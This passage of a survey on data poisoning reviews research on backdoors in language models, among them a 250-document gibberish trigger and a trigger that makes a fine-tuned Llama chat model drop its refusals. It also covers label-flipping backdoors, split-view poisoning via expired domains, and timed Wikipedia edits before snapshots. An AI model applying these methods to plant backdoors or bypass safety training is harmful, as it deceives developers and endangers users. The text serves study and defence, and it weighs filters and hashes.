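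Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested the assumption by fixing the number of poisoned documents while varying model size and the amount of training data. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that earlier research had found to make the best use of computing power, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. The datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset at random positions and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

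The backdoor made the model produce gibberish after a short trigger phrase. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, then 400 to 900 random tokens. Souly and colleagues tested each model by giving it 300 text openings with and without the trigger and comparing the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, because the text was then noticeably degraded.

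The increase exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 documents, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training data for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest. The backdoor worked about equally well in both models, although the largest had seen more than 20 times as much clean text.

The result applies to injection even though the paper's threat model describes an attacker who modifies examples, because the poisoned documents are new texts written for the attack. Even if each one had replaced a clean document, losing 250 documents from a corpus of this size would hardly matter.

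It also contradicts the one-feature classifier, in which ten times as much clean data made the attack about nine times weaker. The results probably differ because clean and poisoned examples all affect the same mean in the small classifier, whereas clean web text never contains the trigger, so more of it adds no evidence about what should follow the trigger. Souly and colleagues also suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which would offset any dilution. But that can't explain why the attack worked about as well in the runs with half and double the data, where the clean data grew fourfold while the model size stayed fixed.

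In a second set of experiments, Souly and colleagues planted a different behaviour, in which the model switches from English to German after the trigger. To save computing power, they resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from saved checkpoints. They varied the share of poisoned samples from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended mostly on the number of poisoned samples the model had trained on. Each poisoned sample was less effective when a training batch contained many of them. They suspect this is because the model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data, and a dense batch uses many samples in one update.

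The number of poisoned samples a backdoor needs can vary. In one Pythia experiment, the backdoor became reliable after four batches made up entirely of poisoned text, or roughly 4,000 samples. Such dense batches are inefficient, so an attacker would need fewer, but the experiments give no evidence that 250 documents are enough for every behaviour.

Fine-tuning gave similar results. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Increasing the harmless training data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples required. They also fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public interface to test the language switch, and between 50 and 90 poisoned examples gave a success rate above 80% at all three dataset sizes. The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters,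 had a much larger effect than dataset size. Lowering it by a factor of 16 raised the number of poisoned examples required from 20 to 90 in a dataset of 1,000.

The Llama experiment always used equal numbers of poisoned examples and harmful requests with a proper refusal. Only the amount of harmless material grew, so the model was never trained on many refusals alongside a few poisoned examples. This limits what the experiment shows, because a company's real safety data would presumably contain many more refusals.

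Attackers also gain this capability differently at the two stages. For pretraining, they can publish web pages. For fine-tuning, developers often buy examples from outside contractors, so an attacker would have to infiltrate that group, a possibility that Souly and colleagues say is less well studied.

They say they haven't demonstrated a complete attack. They placed the documents directly in the training data, whereas a real attacker would have to get pages past a developer's crawler and filters. They also didn't show that a backdoor planted in pretraining survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Their small-scale tests suggest that it may not. Continued pretraining on clean text slowly weakened the language switch in Pythia, and fine-tuning on German questions with English answers reduced its success rate almost to zero. For GPT-3.5-turbo, 50 to 100 such examples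 weakened the backdoor substantially. These tests train directly against the planted behaviour, which a developer could do only after guessing what it was. Other researchers have found backdoors that persist in larger models, but they planted them after pretraining.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) raises two further objections: producing gibberish is much simpler than, say, searching an agent's memory for secrets and sending them to an attacker, and the largest model tested was far smaller than the leading commercial ones, which often have a different architecture too. The study therefore makes poisoning large corpora more plausible but doesn't prove that 250 documents could plant a complex behaviour in a leading commercial model. This seems right, and the same caution applies to any stronger claim based on the 250-document figure.

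*PoisonForge* (2026), a benchmark for poisoning during instruction fine-tuning, tests more selective attacks, which aim to make a model misbehave on one task and act normally on others. For eleven of the twelve open models tested, the attacks succeeded more than 70% of the time under the settings that were worst for each model. Misbehaviour on other tasks stayed below 0.5%, and scores on standard benchmarks fell by at most one percentage point. The design of the poisoned examples affected the results more than the size of the model. But the attacker almost always controlled 1% of the training data, so *PoisonForge* doesn't test whether the number of poisoned examples required stays constant as datasets grow. Neither of these works repeats the pretraining experiment.

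### Lowering a network's overall accuracy

Injection is much less effective when the attacker wants the model to fail on everything, because the clean data contain thousands of correct examples of the inputs the attacker wants it to get wrong.

Lu and colleagues measured the effect in 2022 with a budget of 3%. For comparison, they also added images with simply the wrong labels.

| Dataset and model | Clean accuracy (%) | Drop from wrong labels (points) | Drop from optimised poison (points) |
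|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 92.35 | 1.52 | 2.79 |
| MNIST, convolutional network | 99.13 | 0.01 | 1.11 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional network | 69.44 | 0.45 | 4.29 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 94.95 | 0.16 | 5.54 |

CIFAR-10 is a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and ResNet-18 is a deeper convolutional network. Wrong labels alone barely affected any of the neural networks. Even when the attacker added as many mislabelled digits as clean ones, the convolutional network for MNIST lost only 0.07 points. The optimised attack did more damage, but it required 162 hours of computing for ResNet-18, plus knowledge of the training data, the model and the training procedure. The attacker can sometimes do without knowing the exact model, since poison designed for the convolutional network worked about as well on the other MNIST models. But the convolutional network lost only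 0.27 points when the poison was designed for logistic regression.

These small drops could mean that injection is inherently weak or that the attacks weren't good enough. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, found some truth in both explanations. They begin with a set of bad parameters that the attacker would like the developer to end up with, and ask whether any added data could produce it. Training settles where the average gradient of the loss is zero, so the added data must cancel the pull of the clean data:

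$$(1-\lambda)\, g(D) + \lambda\, g(D_p) = 0$$

Here $g$ is the average gradient at the bad parameters and $\lambda$ is the contamination rate. The attacker's power depends on how hard a single point can pull. In least-squares regression, which fits a line by minimising squared errors, a point can pull as hard as the attacker likes if it lies far enough away, so any contamination rate above zero is enough. In logistic regression, the pull in the relevant direction can't exceed about 0.28, however extreme the point. If the clean data pull the other way with a strength of 0.14, the attacker has to add at least half as many points as there are clean ones, whichever points they choose. For neural networks, reaching the corresponding threshold is necessary but doesn't guarantee success.

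The same equation can be used for an attack that adjusts the added points until the gradients cancel as nearly as possible. With a budget of 3%, this attack lowered the accuracy of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 by 13.73 points, compared with 5.54 for the 2022 attack, so the earlier attacks had indeed been too weak. But raising the budget to 100%, or one poisoned image for every clean one, increased the drop only to 18.33 points. The attacker's target parameters would have lowered accuracy by 21.69 points, and their threshold was 129 poisoned images for every 100 clean ones.

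The stronger attack also benefits from images that could be hard to submit, because ordinary image files can hold only a limited range of pixel values. When Lu and colleagues restricted the poisoned digits to the range of values found in clean ones, the attack reduced the convolutional network's accuracy on MNIST by 5.87 points instead of 9.55.

An attacker with a budget of 3% can therefore make a good image classifier noticeably worse but not useless. Most attackers would do better to use the same access for a backdoor or a single targeted error, since either requires far fewer points and is harder to notice.

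### Filtering the data

Injected examples come from outside, so the developer can inspect them before training. The survey *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes this kind of defence from training methods that limit the influence of bad examples and from checks on the finished model. The developer also has the advantage of moving second, since the attacker must choose the poisoned examples before seeing how the filter responds.

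One approach is to test how each example affects the model. Nelson and colleagues proposed a filter called Reject On Negative Impact, which trains SpamBayes on 20 emails with and without the candidate email, counts the errors on 50 others, and repeats this with five different samples. Each dictionary email caused at least 6.8 additional errors on legitimate mail on average, while no ordinary spam email caused more than 4.4. A threshold between these values caught every dictionary email and rejected none of the 120 ordinary ones. The filter couldn't detect the focused attack, because that attack harms only a future email that isn't among the 50. It would also miss backdoors, because their triggers don't occur in the developer's validation data. Training a spam filter twice for each email takes little compute, but nobody could train a language model twice for each document in a pretraining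 corpus.

Deduplication, which removes repeated or nearly repeated examples, takes much less computation. It would reduce 101 copies of the same dictionary email to one, but an attacker can avoid this by giving each email a different selection of words. Deduplicating whole documents would probably not remove the 250 pretraining documents, since each has its own opening and random tokens, and only the short trigger is common to all.

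Outlier removal discards examples that look unlike the rest. In the one-feature classifier, ten points at 10 labelled A stand out because they lie far from the class mean. An attacker who expects outlier removal can put them at 6 instead, which halves the shift in the boundary. The filter can therefore limit the damage even if it removes none of the attacker's points.

Lu and colleagues tested Sever on neural networks. Sever removes the training examples whose gradients stand out most in the direction of greatest variation. The table combines their results with those from 2022, all for MNIST and a budget of 3%.

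| Attack | Fully connected network: drop without and with Sever (points) | Convolutional network: drop without and with Sever (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised poison (2022) | 1.50 / 1.32 | 1.11 / 0.98 |
| Gradient cancelling (2023) | 6.10 / 3.22 | 9.55 / 5.55 |
| Gradient cancelling, restricted to the normal range | 3.25 / 2.26 | 5.87 / 4.36 |

Sever prevents much of the damage from the most extreme points but less of the damage from the others. The tests also favoured Sever, because it removed as large a share of the data as the attacker had added, and a real developer doesn't know that share. Removing too little leaves poison in the training set, while removing too much discards unusual but legitimate examples. A simpler method, which removes the 3% of examples with the largest loss, made almost no difference to the 2022 attack.

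A developer can use a language model to flag text with unusually high perplexity. This should easily catch several hundred random tokens in a row, so the gibberish backdoor is probably among the easier ones to filter out. Souly and colleagues caution that real data contain many harmless anomalies, which such a filter would also flag. The German continuations in their other experiment are ordinary prose, so a filter for strange text would be unlikely to remove them. Souly and colleagues also cite Bouaziz and others (2025), who taught a model responses that never appeared in its training data, so a developer who searched the data for those responses would find nothing to remove.

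## Data modification: changing, relabelling or removing examples

Before a developer trains on clean examples, websites host them, annotators label them, filters discard some of them, and someone stores the rest. Anyone who controls one of these steps may be able to alter examples that the developer would have used anyway. An injection attacker can only try to outweigh the clean data, whereas a modification attacker can also reduce the amount of it.

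### Four powers and who holds them

Chakraborty and colleagues assume that an attacker who modifies data has full access to the training data. In practice, that access consists of four separate abilities, and most attackers have only one or two of them.

Annotators can change labels. *Label Poisoning is All You Need* (Jha, Hayase and Oh, 2023) gives the example of ImageNet, which has more than 14 million photographs. Its labels came from workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk marketplace, where anybody can label images for a small fee. These workers see the images but can't alter them.

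Whoever hosts a file can change its features. This includes the owner of a website whose pictures appear in a dataset and anyone who edits a photo before posting it. Hosts usually cannot control the label.

Anyone who collects or filters the data can remove examples, and so can a host who takes a file down. An attacker who can only remove examples can't add false evidence, so removal probably matters most for classes or topics that already have few examples. Papernot and colleagues describe no attack that works by removal alone.

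Anyone with write access to storage, such as an employee or an intruder, can replace whole examples, labels included.

In the classifier with one feature, where the boundary starts at 5, ten changes have very different effects depending on the power:

| Power | Ten changes | Mean of A | Mean of B | New boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing features by at most 1 | A's ten points at 0 become 1 | 2.10 | 8 | 5.05 |
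| Removing examples | A's ten points at 0 disappear | 2.22 | 8 | 5.11 |
| Changing labels | B's ten points at 6 become A | 2.36 | 8.22 | 5.29 |
| Replacing examples | A's ten points at 0 give way to points at 10, labelled A | 3 | 8 | 5.50 |

Replacement has the largest effect because class A loses ten low values and gains ten high ones. Adding the same ten points without removing anything moved the boundary only to 5.36.

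Relabelling raises both means, since B loses its lowest points to A. If B had ten points at 10, relabelling those instead would raise A's mean further but lower B's, and the boundary would move only to 5.25. The most useful labels to flip in this classifier therefore belong to examples near the boundary, where a wrong label looks like an honest mistake.

The replaced points kept their label, so an attacker who could change features without limit could also move the boundary to 5.50. The limit of 1 in the table is closer to real attacks, where changes to an image must be too small to notice. A limit on each change matters less if the attacker can change every example. Raising all 200 points by 1 would move the boundary to 6, provided none of them starts above 9.

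### Flipping labels

*Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise* (2011) is an early study of attacks that change only labels. According to a summary by Papernot and colleagues, an attacker who chose labels at random had to flip about 40% of them to degrade the classifiers. Flipping about 30% had a comparable effect when the attacker started with points that the model classified confidently.

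Both figures are very high for tasks with two classes, where flipping half the labels at random would have left no connection between inputs and labels. Papernot and colleagues doubt that the results for random flipping would generalize to tasks with more classes, where a swapped label does less harm. Choosing the flips also took a lot of computation, because the attacker had to train a new model to measure the effect of each candidate.

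Mislabelled images barely harmed the neural networks that Lu and colleagues tested, so someone who controls only labels has more to gain from a backdoor. Jha and colleagues found a way to plant one by changing only labels, which they call FLIP. It works even though an annotator can't add the trigger to the training images, which would seem necessary for a model to learn it.

The attacker first trains "expert" models on a conventionally poisoned dataset, in which images with the trigger carry the target label, and saves their parameters at many points during training. The developer never receives these models. The attacker then returns to the clean images and gives each one a soft label, a list of probabilities over the classes. Starting from saved parameters $\theta_k$, one training step on the poisoned images leads to $\theta_{k+1}$, and one step on clean images with soft labels leads to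 $\phi_{k+1}$. The attacker adjusts the soft labels to minimise

$$\frac{\lVert \theta_{k+1} - \phi_{k+1} \rVert^2}{\lVert \theta_{k+1} - \theta_k \rVert^2}$$

If this were zero at every step, training on the clean images would reproduce the backdoored expert exactly. Matching single steps also means the attacker doesn't have to solve the full nested optimisation. Finally, the attacker picks the $m$ images whose soft labels most strongly favour a wrong class over the right one, and flips their labels.

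Flipping 1,000 of the 50,000 labels in CIFAR-10 (2%) made the trained model assign 99.4% of images with the trigger to the attacker's class and lowered its accuracy on clean images by 1.8 percentage points. A simpler attack that flips the labels of images most resembling the trigger pattern did worse on both measures. The stronger attack takes some effort, since Jha and colleagues used 50 expert models. They report that it still works when the attacker doesn't know the developer's exact architecture, data or training settings.

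Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, repeated the attack with 1,500 flips. With a trigger that lays a faint wave pattern over the whole image, they measured a success rate of 99.73%, compared with a published 99.8%. With a trigger made of small black and white patches, they measured 32.4%, compared with a published 99.9%. Their patch trigger changes nine pixels, while Jha and colleagues put a nine-pixel patch in each of the four corners. This difference may explain part of the gap.

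The attack is less subtle than its 3% contamination rate suggests. To make dogs with the trigger pass as cats, the attacker flipped 1,500 labels, 1,416 of them on dogs. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, so the attacker mislabelled 28% of all dogs, and about 23% of the images labelled "cat" were not cats. Somebody who looked at 50 images labelled "cat" would probably find about a dozen errors. The attacker also has to choose which images to mislabel from the whole training set, so the attack suits an annotation firm or a large group of colluding workers much better than one person with a small batch.

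The owner of a model can also control the labels used to train another. In knowledge distillation, a developer trains a student model on a teacher model's predictions instead of human labels. If the student is trained only on clean images, an ordinary backdoor in the teacher doesn't carry over, so some researchers had recommended distillation as a defence. When Jha and colleagues tested this, the trigger worked 99.8% of the time on the teacher but only 0.2% of the time on the student. However, a version of FLIP that keeps the soft labels instead of rounding them did plant a backdoor in the student.

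### Auditing labels

A developer who suspects that some labels are wrong can compare each image with similar images and delete it if its label disagrees with theirs. It is difficult to decide which images count as similar. Most published defences measure similarity using the internal features of a model trained on the suspect labels, and that model has already learned to treat the mislabelled dogs as cats.

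Dey and Islam tested how much this matters by changing only the features the check used. They scored each version by the probability that it ranks a random flipped example as more suspicious than a random correct one, so guessing would score 0.5. On the attack that relabels dogs as cats, the check scored 0.546 with features from the poisoned model and 0.967 with features from DINOv2, a public image model that was not trained on the labels.

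Good detection doesn't guarantee a safe model, however, and the developer loses clean data to the deletions. SPECTRE, the defence that Jha and colleagues found most effective, cut the attack's success to about 1% in Dey and Islam's reproduction, but it deleted 20% of every class, or 10,000 images, to get rid of 1,500 bad labels. For an attack that makes the model classify trucks as deer, a check that compares each image with the average of each class in DINOv2's features deleted only 6%. The retrained model was more accurate and the attack less successful than with SPECTRE. On three pairs of more similar classes, such as dogs and cats, about a quarter of the attack's success remained. The check was also the first to fail against an attacker who knew about it and chose which labels to flip accordingly.

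### Images that teach a network nothing

People who post photos online can change the features of their own training examples. *Unlearnable Examples* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2021) aims to help them stop companies from training on their pictures without permission. The "attacker" is the person in the photo, who adds noise that viewers won't notice but that makes the picture useless for training.

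Huang and colleagues search for noise that makes each image too easy:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\; \min_{\delta_i}\; \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i + \delta_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $\delta_i$ is the noise for image $i$, which can change each pixel value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The procedure trains a network for a few steps, adjusts the noise to reduce the loss further, and repeats this until the network makes almost no errors. When another network later trains on these images, its loss is close to zero, so little error remains from which it could learn what the images show. When Huang and colleagues treated all the training images in CIFAR-10, the accuracy of a ResNet-18 network on clean images fell from about 95% to 19.93%.

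Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, did the opposite and made each image as hard as possible for a network already trained on clean data. In one version, they altered every picture of a dog until that network classified it as a cat, but left the label as "dog". A new network trained on such pictures learns to associate cat-like features with the label "dog", so it classifies real cats as dogs. This explains how accuracy could fall to 6.25%, below the 10% expected from guessing. When Fowl and colleagues tested this explanation by giving the altered images the labels the first network had assigned to them, accuracy rose to 75.69%.

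Huang and colleagues had also tried this kind of noise and concluded that it doesn't stop a network from learning when each image has its own noise. They used 20 optimisation steps per image, while Fowl and colleagues used 250 and allowed for the random crops and flips that developers apply during training. The earlier noise may have been too weak.

Both methods need control of nearly every image. The table gives accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images when the attacker alters only part of the training set. For comparison, it gives the accuracy of a network trained on only the unaltered part.

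| Share altered | Huang and colleagues: all images (%) | Unaltered part only (%) | Fowl and colleagues: all images (%) | Unaltered part only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 19.93 | – | 6.25 | – |
| 90% | – | – | 85.34 | 82.30 |
| 80% | 86.85 | 84.30 | 88.23 | 87.90 |
| 50% | – | – | 92.20 | 92.48 |
| 20% | 94.38 | 93.75 | 93.65 | 93.90 |
| 0% | 94.95 | – | 94.56 | – |

In the one-feature classifier, shifting 80% of the points would have 80% of the effect of shifting them all, because every point counts towards the same mean. A neural network can instead learn from the images that remain clean. Training on the clean 10% alone gave an accuracy of 82.30%, and adding the altered 90% raised it only to 85.34%, so altering an image was roughly equivalent to deleting it.

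That makes the technique a poor way to sabotage a large dataset, but deletion is what the owner of a photo wants. Huang and colleagues altered all the photos of 50 people in a face recognition dataset that also included more than 10,000 other people. A model trained on the dataset recognised clean photos of those 50 people 16% of the time, compared with 86% for everybody else. With the noise from Fowl and colleagues, the figure for the protected group was 8%. But the protection should fail for anyone with enough unaltered photos already online, for the same reason that the clean 10% was enough for CIFAR-10.

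Companies can also use adversarial training, which alters every image at each training step to raise the loss, within a similar pixel limit, and trains the network on the result. The network learns to ignore changes of that size, including the protective noise. Accuracy recovered to 79% against the noise from Huang and colleagues, even though they had made it slightly stronger for this test, and to 83.01% against the noise from Fowl and colleagues. Other countermeasures that Fowl and colleagues tried did much worse, with accuracy of 11.94% for blurring the images and 24.61% for adding noise to the gradients.

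Adversarial training takes a lot of computation and lowers accuracy even on clean data. Fowl and colleagues cite a drop from 76.13% to 47.91% on ImageNet. A company might accept that loss for a face recognition system it couldn't build otherwise, but would be unlikely to accept it for a general image classifier.

Researchers have since found ways to counter both the developer's defence and the noise. *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022) describes noise that keeps the loss low even after the developer's adversarial changes. *Poisons that are learned faster are more effective* (2022) reports that the noise from Fowl and colleagues works less well if the developer trains for fewer passes over the data. The developer has the advantage because a person can add noise only once, before posting the photo, while a developer that has stored the photo can try every countermeasure published afterwards.

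### Buying images that a dataset already lists

Maintainers of large image datasets often publish a list of web addresses and captions instead of the images themselves, because of storage costs, privacy and copyright. Each developer downloads the images separately, perhaps years later. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that an image can change in the meantime. They call an attack that exploits such changes "split-view poisoning", because the maintainer and the developer see different images at the same address.

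The easiest way for an attacker to change the images in a web-scale dataset is to buy expired domains that host them. In LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million images, 0.71% of the images were on expired domains. An attacker could have bought domains hosting 0.01% of the images, or about 40,000, for 60 dollars a year. Older datasets are more exposed, but new ones are also vulnerable. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and some domains expired in that time. On the day it was released, domains hosting 0.1% of its images were already for sale for less than 1,000 dollars in total.

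To find out whether anybody still downloads these lists, Carlini and colleagues bought six domains per dataset and logged the requests. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. (Their server returned an error message for every image.)

The buyer of a domain controls its images but not their captions, so an attacker looks for domains whose images already have suitable captions. Carlini and colleagues simulated this on their own copy of LAION-400M by replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total, and training a model that matches images with text. The model assigned a chosen picture to the attacker's category 60% of the time. A second attack, meant to make a filter for sexual content flag a harmless picture, succeeded more than 90% of the time. For 60 dollars, an attacker could buy control of far more images than either attack needed.

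Replacing an image at an expired domain counts as modification relative to the dataset that the maintainer indexed, because the original image is overwritten. But a developer who downloads the list after the domain expires would otherwise get no image from that address, so the attacker has added an example to that developer's training set.

Data modification is clearer when the owner of a live website swaps an image that the developer would certainly have downloaded. Hosts often change images for innocent reasons. Five months after the release of LAION-400M, about 175 million of its images no longer exactly matched the originals. Carlini and colleagues inspected a few thousand of the domains involved and found nothing malicious.

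These hosts can change what goes into a training set even though they can't open the maintainer's list or any developer's storage. When a dataset consists of web addresses, thousands of strangers have some power to modify the training data. This weakens the objection that real attackers rarely have such power, though the objection may hold for stored records.

### Editing Wikipedia just before a snapshot

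Anyone can change a Wikipedia article, but editors usually undo vandalism within minutes. However, developers who train models on Wikipedia use snapshots of the site, which for the English edition begin on the 1st and 20th of each month. A malicious edit that is live when the snapshot program copies the article stays in that snapshot, even if an editor removes it from the site a minute later.

The program copies articles in a fixed order and at a steady speed, so an attacker can work out when it will reach article $i$:

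$$t_i \approx t_0 + (t_{i,\text{prev}} - t_{0,\text{prev}})$$

Here $t_0$ is the start of the current snapshot, which Wikipedia announces, and the bracketed term is the time the program took to reach the article last time. If it took nine hours then, it will take about nine hours now. The estimates were usually right to within about half an hour. To allow for further uncertainty in the copying times, Carlini and colleagues assumed that an attacker could time an edit to within an hour. About 32% of reversions take longer than an hour.

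Carlini et al. estimate that an attacker could get malicious edits to 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles into a snapshot. For the other languages they studied, the median was 8.2% and the maximum 25.3%. They made no actual edits, and acknowledge that blocked accounts and limits on the rate of editing would keep a real attacker well below these figures. But an attacker who cares about one topic needs to edit only a few articles and can try again if an edit fails.

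Wikipedia could make this attack much harder by copying articles in random order over 24 hours. Editors take 2.5 hours on average to catch vandalism, so a single edit at a random time would miss the snapshot about 90% of the time. Wikipedia could also hold each snapshot back for a day and apply the corrections that trusted editors make in that time. A one-day window would catch 90% of vandalism, compared with 50% for a five-minute window. Neither change would help much with articles that hardly anybody watches.

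### Hashes and what they cost

For lists of images, Carlini and colleagues recommend cryptographic hashes. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file into a short string, and nobody knows how to produce a second file with the same string. The maintainer publishes each image's address and hash. The developer's software hashes each downloaded image and discards it if the result differs from the published hash.

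This stops split-view poisoning as long as the maintainer computed the hashes before the attacker changed anything. It doesn't help against images that were malicious from the start or annotators who supply wrong labels. A host can also still make the software discard an image by changing a single pixel, but can no longer replace it with another. In the one-feature classifier, replacing examples puts the boundary at 5.50, while removing them puts it at 5.11.

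Software that checks hashes also discards every image that changed for harmless reasons, such as a website resizing or recompressing it. Carlini and colleagues measured this on Conceptual Captions 3M, a 2018 dataset for which they had the original files. Of its 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million of those matched their original hash. Requiring a matching hash would therefore have discarded 1.8 million available images, nearly all of them presumably harmless. Perceptual hashes tolerate small changes and would keep more of these images, but an attacker can design a poisoned image to have the same perceptual hash as the original.

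After Carlini and colleagues contacted them, the maintainers of six datasets added SHA-256 hashes: Conceptual Captions 3M and 12M, LAION-400M, and the three parts of LAION-5B. The researchers also added an optional check to img2dataset, the program behind about three quarters of the downloads they observed. COYO-700M had only perceptual hashes. Falcon RefinedWeb, OBELISC and MMC4-FF, which appeared in 2023 after the first version of the paper, had no hashes.

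Publishing hashes is also not enough if developers don't check them. PubFig and FaceScrub, two older collections of celebrity faces, already had hashes, but of the six most popular download scripts for each, only one verified them.

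## How much stronger modification is than injection

In the classifier with one feature, replacing ten examples moved the boundary about 1.4 times as far as adding ten did. That is only one small model, but learning theorists and statisticians have proved general results comparing modification with injection, mostly under other names. In many of the problems they studied, an attacker who can replace examples needs roughly half as many as one who can only add them. In some other problems, all artificial so far, the advantage has no upper limit. All these results assume that the attacker can't change the learning algorithm.

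### Noise models for the two capabilities

A classic model of injection comes from the statistician Peter Huber, who assumed in 1964 that the data come from a mixture:

$$(1-\eta)\,\mathcal{D} + \eta\,\mathcal{E}$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of clean examples, $\mathcal{E}$ is any distribution the attacker chooses, and $\eta$ is the contamination rate. The attacker can dilute the clean data but can't select which clean examples the learner sees. Huber's attacker chooses $\mathcal{E}$ before seeing any data. In a stronger version, called additive noise, the attacker sees the clean sample before adding points.

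Malicious noise, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1985, is less obviously a model of injection. Each time the learner is due to receive an example, the attacker has a probability $\eta$ of being allowed to replace it with anything. By the sorting test, this overwrites rows. But the clean examples that disappear are chosen at random, and a random sample that has lost a random 2% of its members is still a random sample, only slightly smaller. *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries* (Blanc, Lange and colleagues, 2022) proves that Huber's model, malicious noise and additive noise are equivalent. A learner that copes with one of them can be turned into a learner that copes with the others, and the data and computing time it needs grow only polynomially.

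Modification corresponds to nasty noise, which Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz introduced in 2002. The attacker sees all $n$ clean examples, picks about $\eta n$ of them and replaces them with anything. Statisticians call the same model strong contamination. Shen (2021) points out in *Sample-Optimal PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Malicious Noise* that this attacker can change the distribution of the remaining clean examples. If a class makes up 1% of the data, an attacker who can replace 1% of the examples can delete the whole class.

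The nasty attacker's second advantage is that it sees the whole sample before acting, while the malicious attacker sees only the examples so far. *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (Blanc and Valiant, 2026) shows that, for any given type of change, a learner can cancel the benefit of seeing the data by collecting a larger sample and training on a random part of it, because the attacker doesn't know which part that will be. However, the guarantee requires a sample that grows with the fourth power of the original one, so a learner that needs 1,000 examples would have to collect something like a trillion.

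Some extra data is necessary against an attacker who sees the sample. *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (Canonne, Hopkins and colleagues, 2023) studies how to decide whether high-dimensional data have a mean of zero. When the number of dimensions is very large and the attacker controls 1% of the data, the learner needs about 100 times as many examples against this attacker as against one who doesn't see the sample, ignoring logarithmic factors. This holds even if the attacker can only add points. So knowledge of the sample can increase the data needed to resist an attack, but it rarely decides whether resistance is possible. The more important difference between the two models is what the attacker can change.

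### Two explanations for the same data

Suppose the learner knows that the true labels come from some function in a given family and wants to find that function. Its error is the share of future clean inputs that it misclassifies. For almost any family, the lowest error that a deterministic learner can guarantee is

$$\frac{\eta}{1-\eta} \;\text{ under malicious noise} \qquad\text{and}\qquad 2\eta \;\text{ under nasty noise.}$$

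Kearns and Li proved the limit for malicious noise in 1993. The limit for nasty noise comes from the 2002 paper that introduced that noise model.

Both follow from the same argument, which uses two functions, F and G, that give the same label everywhere except in a small region containing a share $\varepsilon$ of the clean inputs. The attacker tries to make the data look the same whichever function is the true one. If that works, the learner has to guess, and a wrong guess gives an error of $\varepsilon$.

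Say the region contains 10% of the inputs, the training set has 1,000 examples, and F is true.

- An injection attacker who controls 91 of the examples leaves 909 clean ones, of which about 91 fall in the region with F's label. The attacker puts all 91 of its own examples there with G's label.
- A modification attacker starts with 1,000 clean examples, of which about 100 fall in the region. It relabels 50 of them.

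In both cases the region ends up with equal numbers of each label. The injection attacker must match the clean examples in the region one for one, so it needs $\eta = (1-\eta)\varepsilon$. The modification attacker removes one piece of evidence for F each time it creates one for G, so it needs only $\eta = \varepsilon/2$. To keep the error at 10%, a developer can therefore tolerate a contamination rate of up to 9.1% under injection but only 5% under modification. The ratio between these rates is closer to two when the error is small. For an error of 1%, they are 0.99% and 0.5%.

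The modification attacker in this argument only changes labels, so the limit of $2\eta$ applies even when the attacker is just a dishonest annotator who sees the whole dataset. A randomized learner can do better by tossing a coin for each input in the region, which gives an expected error of 5% whichever function is true.

These limits concern average error on clean inputs, which never contain a trigger, so they are nearly irrelevant to backdoors. The 250-document attack on language models contaminated so little of the training data that neither formula would have given cause for concern.

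### Learners with limited computing time

A learner with unlimited time can try every function in the family and keep the one that agrees with the most training examples. This reduces the error to a small multiple of $\eta$ under either kind of noise. Real learners can't search this way. In *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2026) ask whether modification gives the attacker a bigger advantage over injection when the learner must be efficient, meaning that it runs in time polynomial in the size of the problem. The answer depends on what the learner can assume about its inputs.

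If the learner has to work for every possible distribution of inputs, the two kinds of noise are essentially equivalent. Suppose an efficient learner achieves an error of $\varepsilon$ under malicious noise at rate $\eta$. Then there is an efficient learner that achieves

$$1.01\,\big(\varepsilon(1-\eta) + \eta\big)$$

under nasty noise at the same rate. "Equivalent" is a little generous, because the error can double. With $\eta = 5\%$, the best possible error under malicious noise is 5.3%, and the formula turns this into 10.1%, just above the limit of $2\eta$.

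The proof treats a replacement as a removal followed by an addition. The learner is assumed to handle additions. Removing some clean examples is the same as drawing the remaining ones from a different distribution, and this learner works for every distribution, so it still learns the function well on the inputs that remain. It may be wrong on everything the attacker removed, which accounts for the extra $\eta$ in the formula. The last step deals with the nasty attacker's knowledge of the sample and uses the result of Blanc and Valiant.

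Blanc, Huang and colleagues also found that nasty noise can defeat a common method of choosing between models. Developers often train several models and keep the one that does best on examples held out from training. This works because the held-out examples are independent of the training examples. An attacker who alters the dataset before the developer splits it can coordinate the changes across both parts. The usual method then provably fails in some cases, so the researchers had to devise a more complicated one.

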